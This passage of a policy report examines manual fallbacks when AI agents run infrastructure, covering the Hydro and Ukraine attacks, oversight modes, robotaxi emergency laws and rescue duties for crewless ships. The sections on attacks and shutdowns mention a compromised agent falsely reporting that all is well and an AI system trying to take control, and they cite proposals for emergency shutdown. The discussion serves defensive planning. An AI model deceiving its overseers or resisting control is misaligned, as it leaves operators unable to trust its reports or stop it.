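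Newspapers wrote that the pensioners had saved Hydro, but Molland would not go that far. Neither he nor Briggs says how many returned or how much production they restored, and both accounts come from organisations with a reason to present the recovery as a success. Still, Molland's admission that the workforce lacked the knowledge is more believable because it is unflattering to Hydro. He also said the company had automated too much in places and removed "a few too many buttons", and that it makes sense to put some manual controls back.

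Manual work kept much of the company running, but the attack was still expensive. Hydro initially estimated that the first week cost 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales in Extruded Solutions. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019* put the cost for the year at 650 to 750 million kroner, and a later Hydro summary gives a total of about 800 million. If these estimates are right, the first week accounted for around two fifths of the loss, although the disruption lasted many more weeks. A fallback that works on the first morning is therefore worth much more than one that staff have to reconstruct over two weeks.

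### If AI agents had replaced the staff

The two recoveries had several ingredients in common, and replacing the staff would affect each of them differently.

| Ingredient | During the attacks | If AI agents had replaced the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Manual controls | Crews could close breakers by hand, but some Hydro machines had lost their buttons | They remain only if the owner pays to maintain them |
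| Staff on site or nearby | Ukrainian crews reached the substations within hours | Mostly gone, except for people who repair equipment |
| Paper records | One Hydro plant had its orders in a binder | Cheap to keep, if someone makes the agent print them |
| People who remember | Pensioners taught employees to run machines by hand | Available for some years, then gone |
| Separate systems | Hydro's power stations did not share its IT | They remain, unless the owner connects the same agent to all of them |

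Recovery by hand depends a lot on which jobs the agents take. If agents had replaced only the control-room operators in Ukraine, the recovery might have gone much the same way, because the operators were locked out and the field crews did the switching. The recovery would have failed if the company had also dismissed the crews or bought breakers that nobody could close on site.

An AI agent might also have prevented the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory lists 48 signs of the intrusion that appeared before the power went out. Staff had a fairly good chance of noticing 34 of them, over a period of up to 575 days. Software can check every log continuously. The best defence of Ukraine's grid may well have been an agent checking logs in the months before the attack and crews driving out to operate it by hand on the day.

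Once attackers control the company's computers, however, the company also loses any agent running on them, and the agent could even be working for the attackers. CISA advises companies to plan on the assumption that their control system is working against safe operation. The Ukrainian operators knew something was wrong when their cursors moved on their own, but an agent that attackers have manipulated may keep reporting that all is well. A company can carry out its plan only if someone there can check the agent's reports against a gauge.

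Using the same agent everywhere would add a risk of common-mode failure. The three Ukrainian companies each had a different control system, so the intruders had to learn how to operate all three. If the companies had all used one supplier's agent, a single break-in method might have worked on all of them. Attacks may also become easier as AI models get better at breaking into networks.

A spare agent on an isolated computer could solve part of this problem. It would cost little while idle and would not forget what it knew. At Hydro, such an agent with a daily copy of the order book might have replaced the binder and a few of the pensioners. In Ukraine, such an agent could not have closed a breaker after the intruders destroyed the remote link, unless there was a robot in the substation. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes that turning a valve, trivial for a person,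 is still a significant challenge for robots in such places.

### Dividing control between people and AI

Sharma and Pursiainen propose four ways of dividing control of critical infrastructure between humans and automation. They suggest that a system should switch between these four ways, or use several at once, depending on the task. They do not want infrastructure to be either fully automated or dependent on a simple human override.

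| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch the system and override it if necessary | Steady operation and predicting maintenance needs |
| Human in the loop | Approve important actions before they happen | Restoring or rearranging a service |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules | Crises, large failures and cyberwarfare |

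The difference between the second and third modes matters most in practice. An AI with a human on the loop acts unless someone stops it, while an AI with a human in the loop waits for approval. Waiting can cause problems, as it did when Waymo's cars queued for human help during the San Francisco blackout. A power company that required approval for every breaker operation could have a similar queue after a storm.

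The four modes determine who may decide, but a fallback also requires people who can act. In Ukraine, the intruders had stolen the staff's login details, so they could have approved their own commands. Afterwards, nobody had a working screen on which to approve commands. If a manager has formal command of a grid but no crews, nobody can carry out an order to restore power.

Sharma and Pursiainen recognize part of this problem. They want systems that people can monitor, interrupt and take over in time, and they call for substantial investment in simulations, exercises and operator experience. Their scheme depends on this training because people would have little to do on ordinary days but a great deal to do in a crisis. Without it, the skills of the people in command would fade, as they did for the pilots who had stopped navigating for themselves.

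Sharma and Pursiainen argue for human command on the grounds that AI struggles with genuinely new situations, though they concede that stress and overload make human judgement worse. Their claim about AI is too sweeping, since the best agents in the AGNI experiments adapted to most of the changes. They have not tested their conceptual framework in a control room, so it is unclear whether human command would lead to better decisions. The need for a fallback is easier to defend, since even a very capable agent can lose power or its network connection.

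The European Union's AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas or water supply as high-risk. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them, but does not prohibit fully automated operation. Even people who oversee a waterworks' AI system very well may be unable to run the waterworks without it.

### Surviving a shutdown of AI

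Governments, as well as attackers, might turn off the computers if AI systems begin to operate outside anyone's control. In the worst cases, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), they might have to shut down the infrastructure that the AI runs on, including data centres, networks and even the power supply. Gruetzemacher argues that societies should prepare for such a shutdown in two ways.

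The first step is to make sure people can still stop the systems. For example, every large power plant would keep a physical way to shut it down quickly that nobody could bypass through a computer, and two people would have to identify themselves on site to restart it. Robots would need regular permission from a human-controlled system to keep working, and the hardware would enforce this.

The second is to limit the harm the shutdown itself does. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicines and power. He thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their work. If leaders know the country can cope, they will be more willing to order a shutdown when necessary. He adds that this might deter an AI system from trying to take control, because the threat of a shutdown would be more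 credible.

Preparation lowers the probability of danger at which a shutdown is justified. Let *H* be the harm that a shutdown would prevent if the danger is real, *S* the harm the shutdown would do, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. On average, shutting down does less harm than waiting if *p* exceeds *S*/*H*. If *S* is a fifth of *H*, leaders should act once they think the danger is more than 20% likely. If preparation halves *S*, that threshold falls to 10%. Leaders would then order more shutdowns that turn out to be unnecessary, but each would do less harm.

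AI agents affect *S* as well. If they run the warehouses, pharmacies and waterworks, shutting the agents down stops those services unless people can take over. Every job that loses its manual fallback makes an emergency shutdown more harmful and a government more reluctant to order one, which is a reason to keep a fallback even for an agent that never fails.

The two cyberattacks are a limited guide to such an event. In Ukraine, the blackout lasted hours and most of the country still had electricity. Hydro's staff worked for six to eight weeks with very little IT, which is closer to a long shutdown, but everything outside the company was working normally. They set up WhatsApp groups to reach one another and could phone customers to ask what they had ordered. A national network shutdown would remove these substitutes, and a power shutdown would stop most machines, whether or not they had manual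 controls.

Companies that supply AI agents also influence how well their customers could manage without them. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) offers 16 indicators for judging whether such companies strengthen or weaken society's resilience. Four concern vulnerability, such as how widely a company's agents are used and how much they may do without approval. Four concern coping with a failure, including whether someone can halt an agent quickly and whether the company repairs the harm. The other eight concern adapting to risks over time, for example by testing agents before release and reporting incidents.

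Simons and colleagues tested the indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was strongest on topics such as security tools and controls on what each agent may access, where resilience helps to sell products. It was weaker on obligations to shut agents down in an emergency, help for people harmed by agents, and public reporting of incidents. Microsoft may do more than it publishes, and one company cannot represent the industry. But the pattern fits commercial incentives, because a firm that sells agents has little to gain from promising to switch them off.

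None of the 16 indicators measures whether a customer could keep operating after switching the agent off. Halting an agent quickly is a good way to cope with a failure if staff can do its work, but a poor one if the agent runs the only water pumps in town. A supplier could help by having its agent regularly produce a plain list of current orders, settings and unfinished tasks that people can read without the agent. This list would serve the same purpose as the binder at Lichtervelde without depending on one sceptical sales manager.

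### What a fallback costs

The obvious objection is the cost of employing people who would spend nearly all their time waiting. Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Fifty substations would need 210 people. Their skills would fade unless they practised, and practising on a live grid can cause a blackout. The company might do more good by spending the money on keeping intruders out.

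This is a convincing argument against paying people to wait, but neither recovery depended on that. Ukraine's field crews presumably had routine work to do, and the sales manager in Belgium was selling tubes. Even the pensioners had learned what they knew in ordinary jobs. The fallback cost little extra because the companies needed these people anyway. The objection gets stronger as agents take over routine work, because a company then has to pay for the crew and its practice solely as insurance.

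The best reply is to keep a manual fallback only for essential functions. A waterworks needs people who can run the pumps and disinfect the water by hand, but customers can wait a month for their bills. The four Ukrainian crews in the example need more than 19 hours to restore all 50 substations. If ten of those supply the hospitals and waterworks, the crews can restore them first, in four and a half hours. Choosing the ten takes almost no effort if someone does it before the blackout and writes the list on paper.

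Hydro's loss gives a rough idea of how much such preparation is worth to a company. If an attack of this size has a one in 50 chance of happening in any year, and a better fallback would halve the loss of 800 million kroner, the improvement would save an average of eight million kroner a year. Spread over Hydro's 170 plants, that is about 47,000 kroner each, enough for paper records and some days of practice but far too little for an extra operator. The probability and the saving are guesses, and Hydro's figure doesn't include the cost of maintaining manual controls. Hydro also already had a fallback when it suffered this loss, so the calculation estimates the value of improving that fallback, not of having one at all.

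Companies can reduce the cost further by sharing resources. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that utilities agree to lend one another equipment and assistance, and that they plan how to run a damaged grid as separate islands until staff can reconnect them. Shared crews work well when one company is in trouble, but they are less reliable when intruders strike three companies within half an hour, or when a fault in a widely used agent affects every company in the agreement at once.

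A company also has to test whether its fallback works. Hydro had detailed plans and had practised for a cyberattack, but it had not imagined one on this scale, and it seems to have discovered only during the attack that nobody could run some of its machines. A company could learn more by switching off the agent for one essential function, at a safe time but without warning the staff, and measuring how long they take to restore the service. A regulator could then compare that time with how long a hospital's generators or a town's water tank will last.

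Regulators have reason to ask for that number, because a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little. Most of the harm from a waterworks shutdown falls on the people who depend on it, whereas a factory's owner bears much of the cost of a shutdown, though insurance may cover some of it, as it did for Hydro. Norwegian law had required Hydro to keep its hydropower stations separate, and they kept running throughout the attack.

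## Rules for driverless cars in emergencies

California's main law on driverless cars and emergency services, AB 1777, passed in 2024 but took effect only on 1 July 2026, six months after the San Francisco blackout. Texas began enforcing lighter rules five weeks before California's law took effect. Both states' rules mostly deal with cars that get in the way and do little to replace the help a human driver might have given.

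### California's rules since July 2026

Under AB 1777, which FindLaw reproduces as part of the state's Vehicle Code, a company that runs cars without a driver has four main duties towards dispatchers, police, firefighters and other emergency officials:

- It must staff a free telephone line whenever one of its cars is on a public road, and a person must pick up within 30 seconds.
- Each car must have a two-way voice link, so that an official standing near it can also reach a person within 30 seconds.
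- If a car has controls that someone on the spot can use, the company must give police and firefighters access to them in an emergency, and train them.
- When an official sends an "emergency geofencing message", which marks out an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

The person who answers must be able to stop the car, make it move as the official directs, or let the official move it. If Waymo had met the 30-second limit during the blackout, dispatchers would have waited at most fifteen and a half minutes in total for answers to their 31 calls, instead of most of two and a half hours. The operator must also have "situational awareness" of all the cars on public roads. Nobody can follow a thousand cars at once, so this presumably means a screen on which the operator can find any of them.

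The two-minute rule gives companies two minutes to send their cars the instruction to leave an emergency zone, but it sets no deadline for the cars to get out. A stalled car can receive the instruction and stay where it is. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* overstates the rule by describing it as a deadline for clearing cars from the zone. On the night of the blackout, San Francisco sent companies "avoid the area" messages about the fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., according to SFMTA. At 5:43 p.m. dispatchers were telephoning Waymo about a car that fully blocked the street.

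The law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action. A fire clearly qualifies, but a crowd gathering for fireworks on 4 July may not, even though a robotaxi stuck in that crowd can block an ambulance too.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, adopted matching regulations on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and may restrict or suspend its permit if its cars enter a closed zone. The emergency provisions took effect with the statute on 1 July.

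AB 1777 depends on these permits for enforcement. The DMV may not renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies fully, which gives a growing company a strong reason to comply. But the company certifies itself, and the section sets no fine for blocking an ambulance. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported criticism in 2024 that the law does not specify what happens after a company receives a notice. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon expert, was less troubled by this in ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*. He said that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and he saw some merit in the argument that keeping count of violations is enough.

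### The 30-minute penalty

A separate law, SB 1246, penalises companies whose cars obstruct emergency operations for more than 30 minutes. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). A city or county can then ask a court for up to $10,000 per car. The 30 minutes start when an official requests a "local incident technician", who must be able to move or tow the car. The company must dispatch the technician immediately, and failing to dispatch one can cost it up to $5,000.

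In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argues on behalf of California's cities that existing law does not require driverless car companies to help at the scene. In August 2025, a driverless car got stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Senator Dave Cortese).

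The clock still allows serious delays. During the blackout, city staff first asked Waymo at 5:28 p.m. to move the car that was blocking an ambulance, and called again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. If the ambulance got stuck at 5:17 and drove on at 5:57, it lost 40 minutes, but only the 29 minutes after the first request would count towards the penalty.

The fines are also small compared with the cost of avoiding them. At an assumed $40 an hour, keeping one technician on duty around the clock costs roughly $350,000 a year, as much as 35 maximum penalties of $10,000. Publicity may have more effect, because companies will have to give the DMV records of their response times, and the DMV will publish summary statistics for each company every quarter.

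Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that an earlier, stricter draft required one remote helper for every three cars, however rarely the cars asked for help, and a technician at the scene within ten minutes, whatever the traffic. The ratio would have required 277 helpers on duty for the 829 Waymo cars in the blackout area, and more than 1,100 employees to staff those posts day and night. The helpers could probably have cleared that evening's queue, but most would have had almost nothing to do for the rest of the year.

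The final law contains neither number. It requires a company to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in its own planning, and enough staff to respond immediately. A company that has not considered a citywide blackout will prepare for too few sessions. The duty to respond immediately does not apply if a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the car, as could easily happen in an earthquake. This exception is fair to the company because it cannot repair the phone network.

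Legislators also had to decide who could be a technician. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, analyzing the June draft in *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), called the requirement that contractors employ at least 50 technicians "seemingly arbitrary" because a small towing company might reach the car sooner. The final text also allows towing firms that already work with the police or transport agencies.

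### Texas

Texas passed its law, SB 2807, in 2025 and has enforced its licensing rules since 28 May 2026. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company that carries passengers or goods without a driver needs an authorisation, which is free and does not expire. The company acknowledges in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law and can reach a "minimal risk condition", broadly a safe stop, if the driving system fails. It also certifies that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety (DPS) a plan for how emergency workers should interact with the vehicle.

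Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 such plans from 16 companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. A firefighter dealing with one car needs the information in these plans. But a company could meet the requirement without working out what it would do with hundreds of stalled cars in a flood.

The state motor vehicle department, TxDMV, can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation if a vehicle's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It first gives the company time to correct the problem, and the company can appeal. TxDMV says it is unlikely to act in less serious cases. It is unclear whether a stationary car that delays an ambulance would meet this standard, because it does not injure anyone directly. The department may, however, suspend a company immediately for failing to report a material change within 30 days, as Gunnels (2025) notes in *Proposed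 Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30*.

Local police can still enforce traffic law, and the public can now file safety complaints online, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Supporters of light regulation can also argue that, because Waymo's cars have a low crash rate, any rule that slows the spread of driverless cars would lead to more crashes.

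### The federal letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the developers of driverless cars. The agency had found "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency responders over several months. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026).

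Morrison insisted that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and noted that human drivers who impede responders face fines and even jail. Crossing a city full of dead traffic lights may require some improvisation, but stopping for a flare is part of ordinary driving, so a car that cannot do it is not ready for everyday use.

Morrison told companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately and to present their solutions at meetings that NHTSA would schedule by the end of July. He threatened enforcement against developers that did not address significant safety concerns. But Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter is not a binding rule, names no company and sets no performance standard. It also did not require the companies to publish their solutions.

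On 30 July, NHTSA invited comments on new guidance, which will cover encounters with emergency responders. In the same package, it allowed Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, introduced a bill in July that would turn some of these demands into law. San Francisco's leaders support it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Like California, Mullin wants a hotline answered within 30 seconds and a two-minute limit for responding to orders to avoid an area. His bill would also require NHTSA to set minimum performance standards within two years, with civil penalties for violations. The transport secretary, meanwhile, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. Depending on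 its terms, the programme could weaken California's rules before the 30-minute penalty takes effect.

### Emergency plans that grow with the fleet

In February 2026, San Francisco made the more ambitious proposal that state regulators require each company to write an emergency operations plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult the city about the draft, and update the plan as the fleet or its service area expands. If the city requested it, the company would also have to test the plan with public agencies, first in a tabletop exercise and then on the road.

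There is a strong case for scaling these plans, because a few employees can collect 20 stalled cars but not 2,000. A joint exercise would test whether people and equipment work together, for example whether a firefighter wearing breathing apparatus can be understood over a car's voice link.

Companies would have to share more data for the city to judge such plans. Waymo published three figures about its stops in the blackout, but SFMTA says the company claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports to the state. The city therefore could not see how long each stop lasted or how close it was to a fire station or a tram line. Waymo also told the regulator that experts have to review the stops manually to evaluate them. San Francisco accepted this and proposed that city staff and the companies review them together.

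Anyone on a public street can see a car that stops there, though a company may have good reasons to keep its travel patterns from competitors. One compromise would be to give emergency planners the detailed records and publish only totals. The quarterly statistics under SB 1246 will help the public compare companies, but a fire chief also needs to know which junctions the cars block.

San Francisco wants participation in the exercises to be mandatory because, in its experience, companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit decision. That is also a reason to repeat the exercises each time a company asks to expand.

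### The record since July 2026

Early signs were poor. The Presidio gridlock came three days after AB 1777 took effect. A week later, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that first responders were still raising concerns about blocked emergency routes and that a city supervisor wanted local fines. NHTSA's letter is less informative about compliance because most of the months it describes came before the new rules.

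In November, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, as Fortune reported. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

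California had acted before anyone was hurt. Texas could also have restricted the cars, but only after finding them likely to cause serious injury and giving the company time to correct the problem. The November events suggest that the cars are poor at recognising unusual road closures, an ability Morrison had demanded in July. They are weak evidence about the hotline or the two-minute rule, which depend on different parts of the system.

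A company could have a high yearly compliance rate and still fail in an emergency. Suppose it receives 10,000 emergency calls in a year and misses the 30-second limit on only 31, all during one evening blackout. Its compliance rate would be 99.7%, even though it failed when the city most needed it. Regulators should therefore report the worst hour as well as the yearly average, and measure how long the last car takes to leave a closed area.

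### What a driver on the spot would do

The rules work in different ways, and only one of them puts a representative of the company back on the street.

| What it does | Rule or proposal | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a human at the scene direct the car | Voice link and access to controls (AB 1777) | 1 July 2026 |
| Supplies more remote humans | Line answered within 30 seconds (AB 1777) | 1 July 2026 |
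| Supplies more remote humans | Capacity for the expected peak in remote sessions (SB 1246) | 1 July 2028 |
| Makes the car leave | Two-minute direction to the fleet (AB 1777) | 1 July 2026 |
| Forces planning | Plans for emergency workers (Texas) | 28 May 2026 |
| Forces planning | Plans scaled to the fleet, with exercises (San Francisco) | Proposed in February 2026 |
| Sends a human to the scene | Technicians and the 30-minute penalty (SB 1246) | 1 July 2028 |

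The technician comes closest to replacing the driver, but arrives later and is there to remove the car. A taxi driver who comes upon a crash can drive an injured person to hospital, but none of these rules requires a robotaxi or its operator to do so.

But AB 1777 may permit it. The remote operator must be able to make the car move "as directed by an emergency response official", and the statute does not limit this to moving it out of the way. A police officer could help an injured person into an empty robotaxi and have the operator send it to a hospital. This would work only if the company had planned for it, and a bystander would have no authority to do the same. Officers could also drive some cars themselves, but not those without a steering wheel. For those, SB 1246 requires remote staff to be able to put the car in neutral, move it as an official directs or switch it off.

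Geofencing messages could even make an evacuation harder, because they send every empty car away. When people needed to get out of Lower Manhattan in September 2001, boats converged there to help. If 829 robotaxis each carried three people and made two trips an hour, they could move almost 5,000 people an hour, but only on clear streets. In a jam, they would be more useful parked. Officials currently have a standard way to send the fleet away but not to call it in. San Francisco's joint exercises would be a good place to try calling it in, perhaps starting with cars for people who cannot walk to a bus.

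In most American states, a passing driver has no general legal duty to take a stranger to hospital, though many would do it anyway. Such a rule would oblige companies to have their robotaxis do the same. A company would
 have to decide in advance when its cars should help, who may ask them to, and who is liable if the passenger dies on the way.

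## Crewless ships and the duty to rescue people at sea

The law requires a ship's master who learns that people are in danger at sea to go and help them, so passing merchant crews become rescuers. The robotaxi rules of California and Texas impose no such duty. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for cargo ships that can operate with few or no people on board. The code keeps the duty to rescue but leaves much undecided about how an empty ship would carry it out.

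### What a ship's master owes to strangers

Halog's *(No) Help in Sight*, a legal study from the German Aerospace Center, traces the duty to the nineteenth century. In an English case of 1880, the chief justice held that the law should not penalise anyone for helping others at sea, for example if the rescue delayed their cargo. The Salvage Convention of 1910 obliged ships' masters to help everybody they found in danger of being lost, even an enemy. It offered a reward for saving property but no comparable payment for saving lives.

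The main rule today is article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Every state must require the masters of ships under its flag to do two things:

- assist anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost
- go as fast as possible to people in distress, once they learn that those people need help, as far as this is reasonable to expect

Neither duty applies if it would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. Halog gives the example of a ship several days away, which could reasonably stay on course if others were much closer. Regulation 33 in chapter V of the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS) also requires ships to assist, and another SOLAS rule requires each ship to have its own plan for getting people out of the water. An Italian court considered the duty so fundamental that two states could not set it aside by treaty.

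The International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF) says the deep ocean has few dedicated rescue vessels or aircraft, so rescue there relies heavily on passing ships. Even in coastal waters, a merchant ship is often the closest help, and rescue services are supposed to ask the nearest vessel first.

As a rough model, suppose these ships are scattered at random and the nearest one is 60 nautical miles away on average. If only a quarter of them could still take people aboard, the average distance to the nearest ship able to help would double to 120 nautical miles, because this distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of such ships.

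| Ships that cannot take people aboard | Average distance to the nearest one that can | Time at 15 knots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 nautical miles | 4 hours |
| 10% | 63 nautical miles | 4 hours 13 minutes |
| 50% | 85 nautical miles | 5 hours 39 minutes |
| 90% | 190 nautical miles | 12 hours 39 minutes |

The first crewless ships would therefore make little difference, and the loss could go unnoticed until such ships were common. But real ships follow lanes, so if one route switched to crewless ships all at once, people in trouble there could wait much longer than in the model.

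### Noticing and deciding without a crew

A computer can receive a distress alert sent by radio or satellite and pass it to shore, but a swimmer or a drifting boat without a radio depends on someone looking or listening. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a navigation system should continuously monitor "all information necessary for safe navigation". A system could navigate safely without ever detecting a swimmer, because a swimmer is no danger to a container ship.

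The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate sounds or calls on VHF, the short-range radio that ships use to contact one another. The code does not specifically require this ability, but under the code a remote control station should be able to monitor the ship's communications, so a person ashore could hear a call for help if they were listening at the time.

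Thermal cameras might spot a swimmer at night better than a tired officer would, but governments have been cautious about giving up human lookouts. In June 2025, they discussed trials in which the number of people on the bridge after dark would drop from two to one, leaving the officer on watch as the only lookout. The general view, according to IMO's draft report of the session, was that this could significantly compromise safety. A crewless ship goes further, since it has nobody on the bridge.

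Somebody has to judge whether an alert is real, because pirates could send a false one to lure a crewless ship off its route. Shipping Australia (2025) discusses a standard procedure that human operators and AI agents could use to assess alerts together before a ship responds. The code's instruction that owners keep out unauthorised people conflicts with making a ship easy to climb from the water. One solution is a ladder that stays up until someone ashore lowers it, but this works only while the ship is connected to shore.

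The decision to respond remains with a human master, who may be in a remote operations centre and must be able to intervene. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) argues that so much human oversight seems to contradict the code's definition of an autonomous ship. But this oversight is helpful for rescue because it leaves a person with the authority to depart from the voyage plan.

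A remote master might be able to do more than a master on board. Article 98 excuses a master from rescues that would seriously endanger the crew, but with nobody aboard, only the ship is at risk. The remote master could send it through smoke or towards a burning tanker that a crew should avoid.

The master could also be overloaded, as Waymo's helpers were in the San Francisco blackout. The code allows each ship only one master at a time, but in 2025 some delegations wanted to postpone deciding whether one master could be responsible for several ships. If one person commands five ships and a storm sinks boats near three of them, that person will have to divide their attention among the rescues. If the connection fails, the ship goes into a "fallback state", a response its designers chose in advance. That response should avoid harm to human life, but the code does not specify that the ship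 should continue a rescue.

### Getting people aboard and keeping them alive

The side of a large cargo ship can be several storeys high. A crew can lower a ladder or net, send someone down to an exhausted swimmer, and haul up people who cannot climb. Halog argues that it is well within technical reach to equip a crewless ship with devices that let people board by themselves, but he reports no trials of such devices.

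The simplest device would be a ladder that a remote operator can lower. It would help a fit sailor in calm water but not an unconscious child, and cold hands soon lose their grip. Inflatable rafts would get more people out of the water if the ship could get close enough to release them without hitting anyone. People who are too weak to climb would need a powered cradle or an unmanned rescue boat.

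Autonomous ships have been tested far more at sailing than at rescuing people. According to The Maritime Executive, the *Zhi Fei* was the first ship to complete a fully autonomous container voyage from end to end. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) describes Japanese trials with four vessels and two remote centres, which aim to prepare autonomous ships for commercial use. A successful autonomous voyage is not evidence that the ship could pick anyone up. Even ordinary deck work is hard to automate. The code also calls for anchors and emergency towing gear that work without a crew, and The Maritime Executive expects equipment makers to need years of development to meet the code.

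Once people are aboard, they need shelter. Halog thinks a crewless ship could have an emergency room with food, water and basic medical supplies, and then carry the survivors to shore. The water would be easy to provide, since twelve people drinking three litres a day each need only 180 litres for five days. But Halog accepts that active medical care, such as setting a broken leg, would be impossible.

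A crewless ship can also be dangerous for survivors unfamiliar with it. Some ships put out engine-room fires by flooding the space with gas that would suffocate anyone inside. The code therefore requires the extinguishing system to give a warning on board before it starts, and the warning has to make sense to a survivor who has never seen the ship.

### The rescue chapter of the 2026 code

Governments disagreed about how much rescue assistance to require from crewless ships. In 2024, an IMO working group called for more discussion of whether these ships should have to provide only limited assistance. IMRF argued that they should meet the same obligations as any other ship. MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reports that the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee decided in June 2025 that crewless ships should be able to assist people in distress and that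 each should have a plan for doing so.

The committee adopted the final code in May 2026. Chapter 21, on search and rescue, has four functional requirements, all of which leave important details to the owner and the flag state (the country where the ship is registered).

| Requirement in the final text | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The master complies with the duties to assist in SOLAS and international law | How much help is reasonable to expect from an empty ship |
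| The ship and its remote centre have a "ship-specific plan and procedures" for helping people | What the plan has to achieve |
| Rescue equipment can be "safely used independently of the presence of crew" | Which equipment the ship must carry |
| Survivors have safe accommodation "until such time as they can be delivered to a place of safety" | How many survivors, and for how long |

Survivors should also have a way to communicate with the remote centre. The chapter is slightly firmer than the draft that Halog studied, which included the provisions on equipment and accommodation only as "expected performances", the code's term for ways of showing that a ship meets a requirement.

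The first of two large gaps is that a flag state may agree to waive any chapter in this part of the code, including chapter 21, on rescue, depending on how the ship will operate. The safety certificate has a box for each chapter, so an inspector could at least see whether chapter 21 had been applied. A waiver would not cancel article 98, which binds states whether or not they use the code, but it could leave a master with a duty to rescue people and no equipment for doing it.

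Second, under the code, the master should be physically on board if any "crew or persons" are. Taken literally, an empty ship would need a master on board as soon as the first survivor boarded. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since chapter 21 provides for survivors to talk to a remote centre. But in 2025 the committee refused to relax the rule, and the final text makes no exception for rescued people. An owner's lawyer could cite it as a reason not to take survivors aboard.

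The U.S. Coast Guard says the code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, though the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships where feasible. The code would not cover crewless passenger ferries like those imagined for the 2001 evacuation of Lower Manhattan.

IMO's code for autonomous ships has applied on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026. Work on a mandatory version is due to begin in 2028, which The Maritime Executive mistakenly gave as the earliest year the code could become mandatory. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the deadline for adoption and 1 January 2032 as the date of entry into force. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036. IMO's road map also includes a check on whether the mandatory code is mature enough, which could change the starting date.

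### Whether raising the alarm is enough

Some legal scholars think that a crewless ship should have to do less than a crewed one. They argue that Article 98 requires only what is reasonable, and that a ship with no one on board cannot reasonably be expected to carry out a rescue. On this view, the ship could relay the alert, report the position and perhaps wait nearby.

Halog replies that the duty to rescue includes preparing for it. He argues that a ship must have some capacity to rescue people, because otherwise requiring its master to go to the rescue would be pointless. He reads the draft code as confirming that passing on a distress signal alone is not enough. He also thinks the case for a lower standard rests mainly on cost, and that cost cannot outweigh a duty to save lives.

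His first argument is convincing. An owner who chooses to build a ship without a ladder should not be able to cite the missing ladder as an excuse. The argument about cost is weaker, because nobody requires a conventional cargo ship to carry a surgeon, even though a surgeon would occasionally save a life. Every ship's capacity for rescue reflects some judgement about expense, and the dispute is about the minimum capacity to require.

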